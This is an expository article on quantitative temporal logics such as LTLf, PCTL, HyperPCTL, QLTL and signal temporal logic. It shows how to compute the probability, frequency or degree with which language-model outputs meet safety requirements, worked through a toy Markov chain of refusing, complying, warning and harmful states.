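# Quantitative temporal logics for checking the probabilistic behaviour of language models

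## Runs, temporal operators and Markov chains

A temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about the order of events, such as "the agent never deletes a file before the user confirms". Most temporal logics classify a requirement as true or false. A quantitative temporal logic assigns a number instead, which may be the probability that a requirement holds, the degree to which one output meets it, or the share of a series in which some event occurs. Computer scientists first used temporal logic to prove programs correct. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Because such a model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, and checking one answer doesn't show how likely the others were.

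In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal reasoning as a single method for proving both sequential and concurrent programs correct. The method is built on invariance, where a property holds throughout an execution, and eventuality, where one situation is always followed sooner or later by another. Hansson and Jonsson (1994) attached probability bounds to temporal formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) and interpreted the formulas over Markov chains, a standard model of step-by-step random behaviour. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied linear temporal logic on finite executions and showed that it can express less in this setting than it first appears to.

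### What a check needs

A check has four parts: a system that produces runs, a labeller, a formula, and a procedure that evaluates the formula.

A run, which much of the literature calls a trace, is one finite sequence of steps. Whoever sets up the check decides what counts as a step. *SpecGuard* (2026), a monitor for attempts to break a chatbot's safeguards over several turns, treats each turn of the dialogue as a step. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for language-model agents that call software tools, treats each tool call as a step and records the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions. For plain text generation, the natural step is the token. The choice of step affects what a requirement means. For example, "a warning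 comes at the next step" refers to the next reply if steps are turns, but to the next token if steps are tokens.

A temporal formula refers to the text only through atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at a step, such as "this text contains personal data". The labeller decides which propositions hold, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the rest of the check. The labeller may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or a second language model acting as judge. The tool built in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) to measure hidden harmful behaviour supports all three. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses functions that turn a string into a whole number, for example a count of male and female terms. A proposition can also compare a running total, such as the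 number of calls so far, with a limit, as in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026).

To check a single run, *SpecGuard* and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* compile the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that updates its state at each step of the run and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. Checking all the runs a system could produce usually requires a model checker, a program that takes a model of the system and a formula and computes whether, or with what probability, the formula holds. Gross and colleagues use an existing model checker called Storm.

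### The operators on a finite run

We number the steps of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the last. A formula is true or false at each step, and a run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. Linear temporal logic over finite runs (LTLf) has the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds operators about later steps. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

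| Operator | True at step i when | At the last step |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | step i+1 exists and φ is true there | always false |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at step i or at some later step | same as φ |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | same as φ |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some step j, at or after i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but excluding j | same as ψ |
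| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true | φ ∨ ψ |

Only next and until are basic, and the other operators are defined from them. De Giacomo and Vardi define F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ always holds if its negation never does. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) derives weak until from until and always, as in the table. According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Pnueli's 1977 logic was based on the single operator "forever", and its successors added "next" and "until". De Giacomo and Vardi's informal sentence about until reverses its two arguments, but their formal clause agrees with the table.

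Andreoni and colleagues work through a run of five steps, numbered 0 to 4. Proposition a holds at steps 0, 1 and 4, and b holds at steps 2 and 3. The formula a U b is true at steps 0 and 1 because a holds until b does at step 2, and it is true at steps 2 and 3 because b already holds. It is false at step 4, where a holds but the run ends before b holds again. The formula X b is true only at steps 1 and 2. It is false at steps 0 and 3 because b does not hold at the next step, and at step 4 because there is no next step.

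That last case causes trouble in practice. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) describes a delivery agent with the rule G(low → X charge), which says that whenever the battery is low, the agent charges at the next step. In the paper's example, the battery is low at the final step, which violates the rule regardless of what else happened. Weak next, a variant of X that is true when the next step satisfies φ or when no next step exists, would let the run pass. Which variant is right depends on why the run ended. If the agent shut down with a low battery, it failed to charge, but if somebody cut off the log at that moment, we can't tell whether the agent charged next.

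Some formulas that engineers use for systems that never stop also lose their usual meaning on finite runs. On an infinite run, GF φ means that φ keeps recurring, and FG φ means that φ holds permanently from some point on. On a finite run, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean only that φ holds at the last step. Someone who uses GF φ to require that a chatbot keep returning to its safety instructions therefore constrains only the chatbot's final turn. The conditional form G(ψ → F φ) still means that whenever ψ holds, φ holds then or later.

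LTLf evaluates the run so far, without assuming anything about what comes next. If a proposition has not occurred after five turns, "eventually" is false, but the sixth turn may make it true. "Always" can change only from true to false. An answer that is harmless for 50 tokens may not be harmless for 500, so a report that harm "never occurred" needs to state its horizon, the maximum number of steps that the check looked ahead.

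### Text generation as a Markov chain

Assigning a probability to a formula requires a model of all the runs and their probabilities. The standard model is the discrete-time Markov chain. The version that Kapoor and colleagues use has a finite set of states, an initial state, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling that assigns to each state the propositions true in it. The probabilities of moving out of any state add up to 1. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives a slightly more general version in which the initial state may be random.

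A process is a Markov chain if it is memoryless, meaning that the distribution of the next state given the whole history equals its distribution given the current state alone (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*).

Language looks like a poor fit. The next word of an answer depends on the question, on the opening sentence and on much else far back in the text, and a chain whose states were single words would lose nearly all of it. The remedy is to make the state bigger. Let the state be the prompt plus all the text generated so far. Everything on which the model bases its next token is then inside the current state, and the memoryless condition holds automatically. If the model has written the tokens y₁ to yᵢ after a prompt x, the state is (x, y₁…yᵢ), and the chain moves to (x, y₁…yᵢ₊₁) with the model's own next-token probability:

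P(sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁) = p(yᵢ₊₁ | x, y₁…yᵢ)

The probability of a whole run is the product of these terms. Suppose that after some prompt, a model gives "I" a probability of 0.8, then "can't" 0.5, then "help" 0.9. The continuation "I can't help" has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model computes these transition probabilities at every step, so nobody has to estimate them from data, as an engineer would have to for a machine that sometimes breaks down.

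Each state contains its entire past, so only one path leads to it, and the chain is a tree. *BEAVER* (2025), a tool that bounds the probability that a model's response meets a requirement, stores the chain as a tree in which each edge is labelled with a token and its conditional probability, and each node represents the text along the path from the root.

Zekri and colleagues use a different chain, which has no horizon. A language model's context window holds at most K tokens. When the window is full, the chain drops the oldest token to make room for the new one, so states can recur and generation can continue forever within a finite set of states. Their toy model has a vocabulary of two symbols and a window of three tokens, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, each with two successors. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) derives much the same construction from the theory of higher-order chains,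 in which the next token depends on the last K tokens, and uses a padding symbol to fill a window that is not yet full. The tree of prefixes is enough for a check with a fixed horizon that fits inside the window.

The computed probabilities depend on sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token distribution. In the toy model of Zekri and colleagues, the chain settled into its long-run distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2. Each Markov chain therefore describes one model, one prompt and one set of sampling settings, and a probability computed at one temperature does not carry over to another. The probabilities can also depend on how runs end. A Markov chain has no last step, so a run ends in a terminal state, which returns to itself with probability 1. This repetition can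 change the truth value only of formulas that use "next" (X). In a terminal state labelled "safe", X safe is true in the chain because the following state is the same one, but it is false at the last step of the corresponding finite run.

In principle, one could build the tree, label it and read off the probability of any formula, but the tree is too large. Kapoor and colleagues put the number of paths at up to |V|^L for a vocabulary V and a horizon of L tokens. Vocabularies typically contain tens of thousands of tokens. With 50,000, a horizon of ten tokens, about half a sentence, allows some 10^47 continuations. For the full context window of GPT-3 (2020), Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 non-zero transitions. Most of these strings are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* argues that grammar and meaning leave far fewer plausible tokens at each step. But the growth remains exponential: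 ten plausible tokens per step still make 10^20 continuations of twenty tokens. Practical methods therefore follow only the most likely branches, draw samples, or merge many texts into one state.

### The example chain

The running example is an extreme case of merging, with only six states, and its probabilities are invented. From the start, the model refuses (0.7) or begins to comply (0.3). After refusing, it ends safely (0.95) or turns harmful (0.05), as when a refusal continues with "but in general terms, one would…". After beginning to comply, it gives a warning (0.6) or turns harmful (0.4). After the warning, it turns harmful (0.5) or ends safely (0.5). The harmful and safe states are terminal. Each state carries one proposition: start, refuse, comply, warn, harm or safe. In a chain built from tokens, each of these states would be an enormous number of separate texts, and no two routes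 to harm would reach the same state.

The chain has five possible runs, short enough to check by hand against three formulas.

| Run | Probability | F harm | ¬harm U warn | ¬harm W warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, refuse, safe | 0.665 | false | false | true |
| start, refuse, harm | 0.035 | true | false | false |
| start, comply, harm | 0.12 | true | false | false |
| start, comply, warn, harm | 0.09 | true | true | true |
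| start, comply, warn, safe | 0.09 | false | true | true |

Three of the five runs end in harm, with a total probability of 0.245, but the most likely run is a safe refusal. An evaluator who looks only at the model's most likely answer will therefore mark this prompt as safe. Kapoor and colleagues show the same problem with a small tree of tokens. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, ends in a safe refusal, although the probability of reaching a harmful continuation is 0.28.

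The last two columns are both plausible translations of "no harm before a warning". The probability is 0.18 with until and 0.845 with weak until. The difference comes entirely from one run, the safe refusal, which contains no warning and needs none. Until requires a warning at some point, so that run violates it. Weak until is the better translation here, but its 0.845 includes the run in which the model warns the user and then produces the harmful text anyway. The probability of a safe ending is therefore lower, at 0.755.

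### Three quantities that look alike

All the numbers computed so far are probabilities across runs. A temporal logic can also return two other quantities. All three often lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

*A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes probability from frequency with the example of an image generator that is repeatedly asked for a picture of an engineer. Each picture is assumed to show a man with probability 0.75. If the first five pictures show a man, two women and two more men, the frequency of men is 0.6, but the probability that the next picture will show a man is still 0.75. A requirement of equal representation in a finished set of six pictures applies to the frequency, because it concerns what the generator actually produced. One can still calculate the probability of meeting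 that requirement before the set is finished. After four pictures with two men and two women, it is 0.375.

Degree is a property of a single run and involves no chance. If a labeller rates the clarity of an answer's warning at 0.6, the score means that the warning is moderately clear, not that the answer has a 60 per cent chance of containing one. Andreoni and colleagues apply the temporal operators to these graded values, so a whole formula receives a value between 0 and 1 on a single run.

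| Quantity | What it measures | Example question | Type of logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability across runs | all the runs that a system could produce from one starting point | How likely is this prompt to lead to a harmful ending? | PCTL |
| Degree within a run | how well one run meets a requirement | How clearly did this answer warn the user before giving details? | LTLf with graded values |
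| Frequency within a series | the share of one finite series in which something holds | What share of these 100 pictures shows a woman? | LTLf with frequency operators |

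## Stating how likely a behaviour is across outputs

In the running example, the harm probability of 0.245 came from adding up rows of a table. PCTL is a notation for stating such probabilities, and limits on them, precisely enough for a program to compute the values. Hansson and Jonsson designed it for requirements such as a response within two seconds of a request for service, with a probability of at least 0.98. This requirement combines an order of events, a time limit and a probability, and PCTL has a symbol for each.

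### State formulas and path formulas

A state formula is true or false at a state of the Markov chain. A path formula is true or false of a run, which the literature on Markov chains usually calls a path. If Φ and Ψ stand for state formulas and φ for a path formula, the grammar is:

State formulas: true, a, ¬Φ, Φ ∧ Ψ, P⋈p[φ]

Path formulas: X Φ, Φ U Ψ, Φ U≤k Ψ

Here a is an atomic proposition, p is a number from 0 to 1, k is a whole number, and ⋈ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the same grammar but omit U≤k for simplicity. The formula "true" holds at every state, and the table defines the rest.

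| Formula | Where it applies | True when |
|---|---|---|
| a | state s | s carries the label a |
| ¬Φ | state s | Φ is false at s |
| Φ ∧ Ψ | state s | Φ and Ψ are both true at s |
| P⋈p[φ] | state s | the runs from s that satisfy φ have a total probability that meets the bound ⋈ p |
| X Φ | run s₀s₁s₂… | Φ is true at s₁ |
| Φ U Ψ | run s₀s₁s₂… | Ψ is true at some sⱼ, and Φ is true at every state before sⱼ |
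| Φ U≤k Ψ | run s₀s₁s₂… | as for Φ U Ψ, with j no greater than k |

The remaining connectives and F follow from these as in LTLf. The standard definition of "until", used here, requires Φ only before sⱼ, but the definition printed in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) also requires Φ at sⱼ. With that extra requirement, "no harm until harm" could never be true, whereas under the standard definition it holds for every run that reaches harm.

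In PCTL, a path formula must appear inside a P operator, and its temporal operator applies only to state formulas. Every temporal operator therefore has its own P.

### The probability of a set of runs

Since terminal states repeat forever, the chain's runs are infinite, and a single run can have probability zero. Kwiatkowska and Parker therefore assign probabilities to cylinders, where a cylinder is the set of all infinite runs that share a given finite beginning. A cylinder's probability is the product of the transition probabilities along that beginning. These values determine the probability of every set of runs that a PCTL path formula can describe.

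In the running example, the beginning "start, comply" has probability 0.3. It splits into "start, comply, harm" with 0.12 and "start, comply, warn" with 0.18. The runs that satisfy F harm form three cylinders that don't overlap:

P(F harm) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.035 + 0.21 = 0.245

It is easy to count the probability of overlapping texts twice. If a labeller marks a text as harmful after 20 tokens and marks its continuations as harmful too, the probability of the shorter text already includes theirs. The sum should include only the probability of each run up to its first harmful point.

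Kapoor and colleagues avoid the overlap by labelling complete continuations of a fixed length and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The sum differs slightly in meaning from the probability that harm occurs at some step. For example, a judge that reads the whole text may accept an answer that gives dangerous advice and then retracts it, even though it would have rejected the first half.

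The notation P=?[F harm] is a query, and it returns the probability itself. P≤0.01[F harm] has a threshold and returns true or false. Both can be evaluated at any state, as the running example shows:

| | start | refuse | comply | warn | harm | safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P=?[F harm] | 0.245 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| P≤0.1[F harm] | false | true | false | false | false | true |

Strict PCTL contains only the threshold form. Katoen stresses in his lectures that a state either satisfies a PCTL formula or does not, even though the formula is about probabilities. The query form is an addition to PCTL, and Kwiatkowska and Parker allow it only for the outermost operator.

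### Step limits, "always" and negation

A step limit in the formula sets how many steps it covers. In the running example, P=?[F≤1 harm] is 0, P=?[F≤2 harm] is 0.155 and P=?[F≤3 harm] is 0.245. The value never falls as the limit grows. *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM, also describes intervals, such as F[10,20] for "at some step from 10 to 20".

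Formulas about systems that can run indefinitely need such limits. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.01 probability of producing harm at every turn, whatever happened before. The probability of harm is about 0.10 within ten turns, 0.63 within a hundred, and 1 without a limit. A chatbot with a per-turn probability of 0.001 would also have a probability of 1 without a limit, so F harm would have the same probability for both chatbots even though one is ten times safer per turn.

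"Always" needs no new rule. G ¬harm is the negation of F harm, so their probabilities add up to 1:

P(G ¬harm) = 1 − P(F harm) = 0.755

The requirement P≥0.99[G ¬harm] is therefore the same as P≤0.01[F harm]. Converting one to the other changes both the operator and the direction of the inequality, and changing only one of these gives a very different requirement.

The negation of the whole threshold formula, ¬P≥0.9[F warn], is true when the probability of a warning is below 0.9, so a model that warns 89 per cent of the time satisfies it.

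A property can hold with probability 1 without holding on every run. For example, suppose a chatbot either answers or asks another clarifying question at each turn, each with probability 0.5. It eventually answers with probability 1, but the chain still contains a run in which it asks questions forever. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that P≥1[Φ U Ψ] is therefore weaker than the corresponding statement about all runs. With a fixed step limit, the two statements are equivalent, because a run can begin in only finitely many ways up to that limit, and each has a positive probability.

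### A probability inside a probability

Because P⋈p[φ] is a state formula, it can appear inside another temporal operator. The service requirement from the start of this section needs this. If one step lasts one second, it becomes:

P≥1[G(request → P≥0.98[F≤2 response])]

The inner P is a test that each state passes or fails. The outer P measures the probability that, in a run, every state with a request passes that test.

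A nested formula can also describe danger that did not turn into harm. In the running example, P=?[F P>0.5[F harm]] is the probability of reaching a state from which harm has a probability above 0.5. The inner formula is true at "comply", where harm has probability 0.7, and at "harm" itself, but false at "warn", where the probability is exactly 0.5. The model reaches "comply" with probability 0.3 and goes from a refusal straight to harm with probability 0.035, so the result is 0.335. This is 0.09 more than the probability of harm, and the difference is the probability that the model begins to comply, warns the user and ends safely. An evaluator who counts only harmful endings would miss that run, even though harm was more likely than not when the model began to comply.

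The inner operator must have a threshold, because the outer operator needs the inner formula to be either true or false in each state. This makes nested formulas sensitive to small errors. If the inner threshold rises from 0.69 to 0.71, "comply" no longer counts as dangerous, and the result drops from 0.335 to 0.245. An error of the same size in the estimated probability at "comply" could have the same effect. Merging texts into one state adds another problem, because the probability of 0.7 at "comply" may then be an average over openings that almost always lead to harm and others that rarely do.

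### One probability for a whole LTLf formula

The alternative to PCTL is to write an LTLf formula for a single run and attach one probability to all of it. Such a formula cannot express "the model never reaches a point from which harm is more likely than not". One run shows what happened but not what else could have happened from each point along it. PCTL states the requirement directly, for instance with a minimum probability of 0.95:

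P≥0.95[G P≤0.5[F harm]]

LTLf is the more natural choice when several events must occur on the same run. "The model warns the user and also causes harm" is (F warn) ∧ (F harm), and in the running example exactly one run satisfies it, with probability 0.09. PCTL does not allow two temporal operators inside one P. Separate queries give 0.18 for a warning and 0.245 for harm, which is compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 0.18. The joint probability also implies that half of the runs with a warning still end in harm (0.09 / 0.18).

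*Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) gives a similar requirement, "99% of the executions answer each request eventually", and explains that it needs PCTL*, an extension of PCTL that lets temporal operators combine freely inside a P. Putting a P in front of each operator changes the meaning, which is easiest to see if answers must come at the next step. Suppose a dialogue has ten requests, each of which gets an immediate answer with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The PCTL formula P≥1[G(request → P≥0.99[X answer])] is true, because each request meets its own target. But the probability that all ten requests get immediate answers, which is the relevant figure for a user who cares about whole conversations, is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so P≥0.99[G(request → X answer)] is false.

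PRISM accepts both kinds of formula, though X still behaves differently at the end of a run than it does in LTLf.

### When to use a threshold

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 0.01 on the probability of harm. A model at 0.0099 passes and one at 0.0101 fails, although over a million answers they would be expected to produce 9,900 and 10,100 harmful ones, a difference that labelling mistakes could easily outweigh. A model at 0.9 also fails, and the verdict doesn't distinguish it from the model at 0.0101.

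The choice between > and ≥ can change the result. Kwiatkowska and Parker check the formula P>0.8[¬a U b] on a six-state chain. It requires the probability of reaching a state labelled b, without first passing through one labelled a, to be greater than 0.8. From the initial state this probability is exactly 0.8, so the formula is false there but would be true with ≥.

Two language models can receive the same pass-or-fail verdict even when their measured probabilities differ greatly. Kapoor and colleagues sent harmful requests, without any attack, to several small open models. Over the likelier continuations, they calculated a harm probability of 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Greedy decoding produced no harmful answer from either. Both models would pass a limit of 0.25, although their harm probabilities differ more than fifty-fold.

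Verdicts also can't be combined the way numbers can. In the running example, "refuse" meets a limit of 0.25 and "comply" does not, but that isn't enough to decide whether "start" meets it. With a harm probability of 0.7 at "comply", the value at "start" is 0.245, which passes. With 0.9, it would be 0.305, which fails, though the verdicts at "refuse" and "comply" would be unchanged. In *Results on the quantitative μ-calculus qMμ*, McIver and Morgan study a logic that gives every formula a value between 0 and 1 at each state instead of using thresholds. They argue that this generality seems necessary for compositionality, the ability to derive the value of a whole from the values of its parts.

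Deciding whether to release a model, or whether an automated test should let an update through, still requires a yes or no. If a company sets the limit before anyone computes the probability, it can't afterwards pick a limit that the model happens to meet. Publishing the probability with the verdict is sensible because it lets readers apply a stricter limit.

A threshold can also save work, mostly when the formula is false. The single run "start, comply, harm", with probability 0.12, refutes P≤0.01[F harm]. To confirm that formula, the checker has to find harmless runs with a total probability of at least 0.99. When runs are infinite, it may be impossible to do this by inspecting them, because no finite part of a run can show that harm never occurs. Ohlmann and colleagues describe a "safe" fragment of PCTL whose formulas, such as P≥1/2[G ¬a], can be refuted in finite time but not confirmed.

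### Expected numbers of events

P measures whether something happens, but sometimes the number of times matters too. For this, Kwiatkowska and Parker extend PCTL with rewards, which are numbers attached to states or transitions. The name is only a convention, and a reward can equally represent a cost. If every transition into a turn that reveals personal data carries a reward of 1, the expected number of such turns in the first ten steps is:

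R=?[C≤10]

The C stands for "cumulative". Suppose that one chatbot reveals personal data in half of its ten-turn dialogues, once in each, and another reveals it at every turn in one dialogue out of twenty. Both have an expected count of 0.5 per dialogue, but their probabilities of revealing any personal data are 0.5 and 0.05, so neither quantity can replace the other.

If the terminal state "harm" itself carried the reward, the chain would collect it again at every step after the harmful ending. With the reward only on transitions into "harm" from other states, each run counts at most once, and the expected number is again 0.245. The expected number of steps until harm is infinite in the running example, because PRISM defines a reward collected "until" some state as infinite whenever the probability of reaching that state is below 1. It therefore doesn't measure how soon harm occurs in the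 runs where it does occur.

### Comparing two prompts

A developer may want to know whether a model treats the same question differently when the user writes in another language. PCTL can't express this comparison, because its P operator compares a probability only with a fixed number, not with another probability. Aldini (2020) also mentions, in *Quantitative Aspects of Programming Languages and Systems over the past 2^4 years*, that probabilistic CTL cannot express one property being more likely than another to hold for some length of time.

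The simplest way to compare two prompts is to run a query for each and subtract. Suppose a second prompt leads to the same states as the first, but with equal probabilities of refusing and beginning to comply. Its harm probability is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.375, which is 0.13 higher than the first prompt's 0.245. If both prompts are initial states of one chain, PRISM returns the range of values of P=?[F harm] over them, here from 0.245 to 0.375. The width of that range is the largest difference between any two prompts, however many there are. A threshold formula is true only if it holds from every initial state.

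Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, built the comparison into the logic. HyperPCTL has variables for states, written σ and σ′, and marks each proposition with the variable it belongs to. It also allows addition, subtraction and multiplication of probabilities. A requirement that no two prompts differ by more than 0.05 becomes:

∀σ ∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) → P(F harm_σ) − P(F harm_σ′) ≤ 0.05

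The proposition "init" marks the initial states, and ∀ means "for all". The paper's example requires the initial states to reach the target with exactly equal probability. Its chain meets this requirement because the probabilities from its two initial states are 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, both 0.44. Two prompts to a language model will almost never give exactly equal probabilities, so a tolerance makes more sense.

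HyperPCTL evaluates such formulas on pairs of states, treating the two runs as independent and multiplying their probabilities. In the example, the model refuses the first prompt and begins to comply with the second with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so a tester who compares one answer to each prompt has a 15 per cent chance of getting the worse result from the safer prompt.

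Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, who had computer security in mind, give the example of a program that holds a secret number. The larger the number, the more likely the program is to end with a public output of 2. A single run doesn't reveal the number, but someone who watches many runs can estimate it from how often the output is 2. A chatbot with confidential instructions could also be tested for this kind of leak, by checking whether the probability of each public answer stays the same whatever the instructions contain.

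Later logics extend the approach. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) introduces HyperPCTL*, which names the random runs themselves and can express strictly more about Markov chains than PCTL*. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) proposes another logic for requirements that relate several runs. For a given pair of prompts, two ordinary queries are still easier. HyperPCTL is useful when each prompt must match some other prompt not chosen in advance, which it can state with "for every σ there is a σ′".

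## Grading how well one output meets a requirement

PCTL adds up the probabilities of the answers that meet a requirement, but it treats each answer as either meeting it or not, which is often too coarse. Suppose two answers about mixing cleaning products both contain a warning. One opens with a clear sentence about toxic gas, and the other mentions ventilation in passing near the end. A judge model might score the first warning at 0.9 and the second at 0.3. A graded semantics applies the temporal operators to these scores to give the whole formula a value.

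Faella, Legay and Stoelinga (2008) give another reason for grading in *Model checking Quantitative Linear Time Logic*. The numbers in a system model usually come from measurement, learning or educated guesses, and a small error in one of them can reverse a true-or-false verdict.

### Minimum for "always", maximum for "eventually"

The logic of Faella and colleagues, QLTL, keeps the syntax of linear temporal logic but lets atomic propositions take any value from 0 to 1. Let g(φ, i) stand for the grade of φ at step i, and let n be the last step. The grade of a run is g(φ, 0). On a finite run, the rules are:

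| Formula | Grade at step i |
|---|---|
| a | the labeller's score for a at step i |
| ¬φ | 1 − g(φ, i) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of g(φ, i) and g(ψ, i) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of g(φ, i) and g(ψ, i) |
| X φ | g(φ, i+1), or 0 at the last step |
| F φ | the largest g(φ, j) for j from i to n |
| G φ | the smallest g(φ, j) for j from i to n |
| φ U ψ | the largest, over j from i to n, of min(g(ψ, j), g(φ, i), …, g(φ, j−1)) |

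Faella and colleagues state their rules for infinite runs, so the score of 0 for "next" at the last step comes from LTLf instead. If every score is 0 or 1, the rules give the same results as ordinary temporal logic, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

If a labeller scores the harm in an answer's four sentences at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, "eventually harm" (F harm) has the grade 0.7, the largest score. Negation subtracts each score from 1, so "always not harmful" (G ¬harm) has the grade 0.3, the smallest of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. The two grades add up to 1 because G ¬harm is still the negation of F harm.

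Until takes a little more work. Suppose the same labeller scores the four sentences for containing a warning at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. To grade ¬harm U warn, we try each sentence in turn as the warning, and grade each attempt by its weakest part:

| Sentence taken as the warning | Warning score | Lowest "not harmful" grade before it | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none needed | 0 |
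| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The formula's grade is 0.8, the score of the best attempt. The harm score of 0.7 in sentence 2 doesn't affect the grade, because the until operator requires harmlessness only before the warning, and sentence 2 contains both the clearest warning and the most harmful content.

Some laws of ordinary logic fail under these rules. "Harmful or not harmful" is always true in LTLf, but its grade on sentence 3 is max(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7. "Harmful and not harmful" gets 0.3 instead of 0. Implication also needs care, because "harm → warn" means "not harmful, or a warning" and so has the grade max(1 − harm, warn). If the harm score never exceeds 0.5, this grade never falls below 0.5, even when the answer contains no warning.

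### One step decides the grade

Faella and colleagues prove that the grade of a QLTL formula on a run always equals one of the scores in that run, or 1 minus one of them. Formulas that contain the constants "true" and "false" can also have the grades 1 and 0. The rules only select scores or subtract them from 1, so a reviewer can trace a grade back to the step that produced it. For "eventually harm", the grade of 0.7 comes from sentence 2.

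But the grade depends only on the worst sentence. For both "eventually harm" and "always not harmful", an answer with harm scores of 0.7 in all four sentences gets the same grade as the answer with a single bad sentence. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection using an object detector that looks for a car in three video frames. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give "always a car" the same value as scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which doesn't help someone who wants to rank videos.

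For some safety requirements, it is acceptable to ignore every score except the worst. If one dangerous sentence is enough to make an answer unacceptable, 96 harmless sentences around it shouldn't improve the grade. Minimum and maximum also use only the order of the scores, so they still make sense when a judge model can tell that one sentence is worse than another but its 0.8 doesn't mean "twice as harmful as 0.4". Any rule that adds or multiplies scores assumes that their sizes are meaningful too. The drawback of relying on the single highest score is that it may be a labelling mistake, and a long answer has many chances for one.

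### Signed robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for numerical signals that builds its formulas from inequalities. The value of a formula is called its robustness. For an inequality such as "harm is at most 0.5", the robustness is the margin, here 0.5 minus the harm score. Under the standard rules, as Khare and colleagues give them, negation changes the sign, and the other operators use minimum and maximum as before. STL formulas usually include a time window, so G[2,5] covers only the steps from 2 to 5 ahead.

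The four sentences have margins of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2. The score for "Harm is always at most 0.5" is the smallest of these, −0.2. Because the score is negative, the answer violates the requirement, by a margin of 0.2. A score of exactly 0 would not show whether the answer meets the requirement.

Unlike a grade without a threshold, the margin shows how much labelling error the verdict can tolerate. A minimum or maximum cannot change by more than the largest change among its inputs, so the answer with a robustness of −0.2 would still fail if the labeller was wrong by up to 0.19 on every sentence. An answer with a robustness of 0.01 passes, but an error slightly larger than 0.01 on one sentence could make it fail.

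When every threshold is 0.5, robustness is the minimum–maximum grade minus 0.5, so "always not harmful" at 0.3 becomes −0.2. The two approaches differ when thresholds vary or when the signals have different units. For example, a requirement might limit harm to 0.5 and length to 200 words. An answer of 150 words with a harm score of 0.2 has margins of 50 for length and 0.3 for harm. The minimum is 0.3, and length doesn't affect it until the answer reaches 200 words. At 260 words the length margin is −60, which is the minimum whatever the harm score. An engineer can rescale the margins to make them comparable, but this means deciding how many extra words are as bad as a given amount of harm.

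### Weighting requirements and penalising delay

One way of meeting a requirement can be better than another. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (2016), a journal article on grading hardware and software, uses "propositional quality" for preferences between different ways of satisfying a formula and "temporal quality" for preferences about how soon it is satisfied.

LTL[F] handles propositional quality. The F stands for a set of functions that the user adds to the logic, each of which turns grades between 0 and 1 into another grade. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, name two basic ones besides minimum, maximum and negation: multiplying a formula by a constant and averaging two formulas. A developer who prefers explained refusals to bare ones could write:

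F(explained-refusal ∨ 0.5 · bare-refusal)

A refusal with a full explanation scores 1, and one with no explanation scores 0.5. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) treats minimum and maximum as quality functions, so the earlier rules for "and" and "or" are two choices among many.

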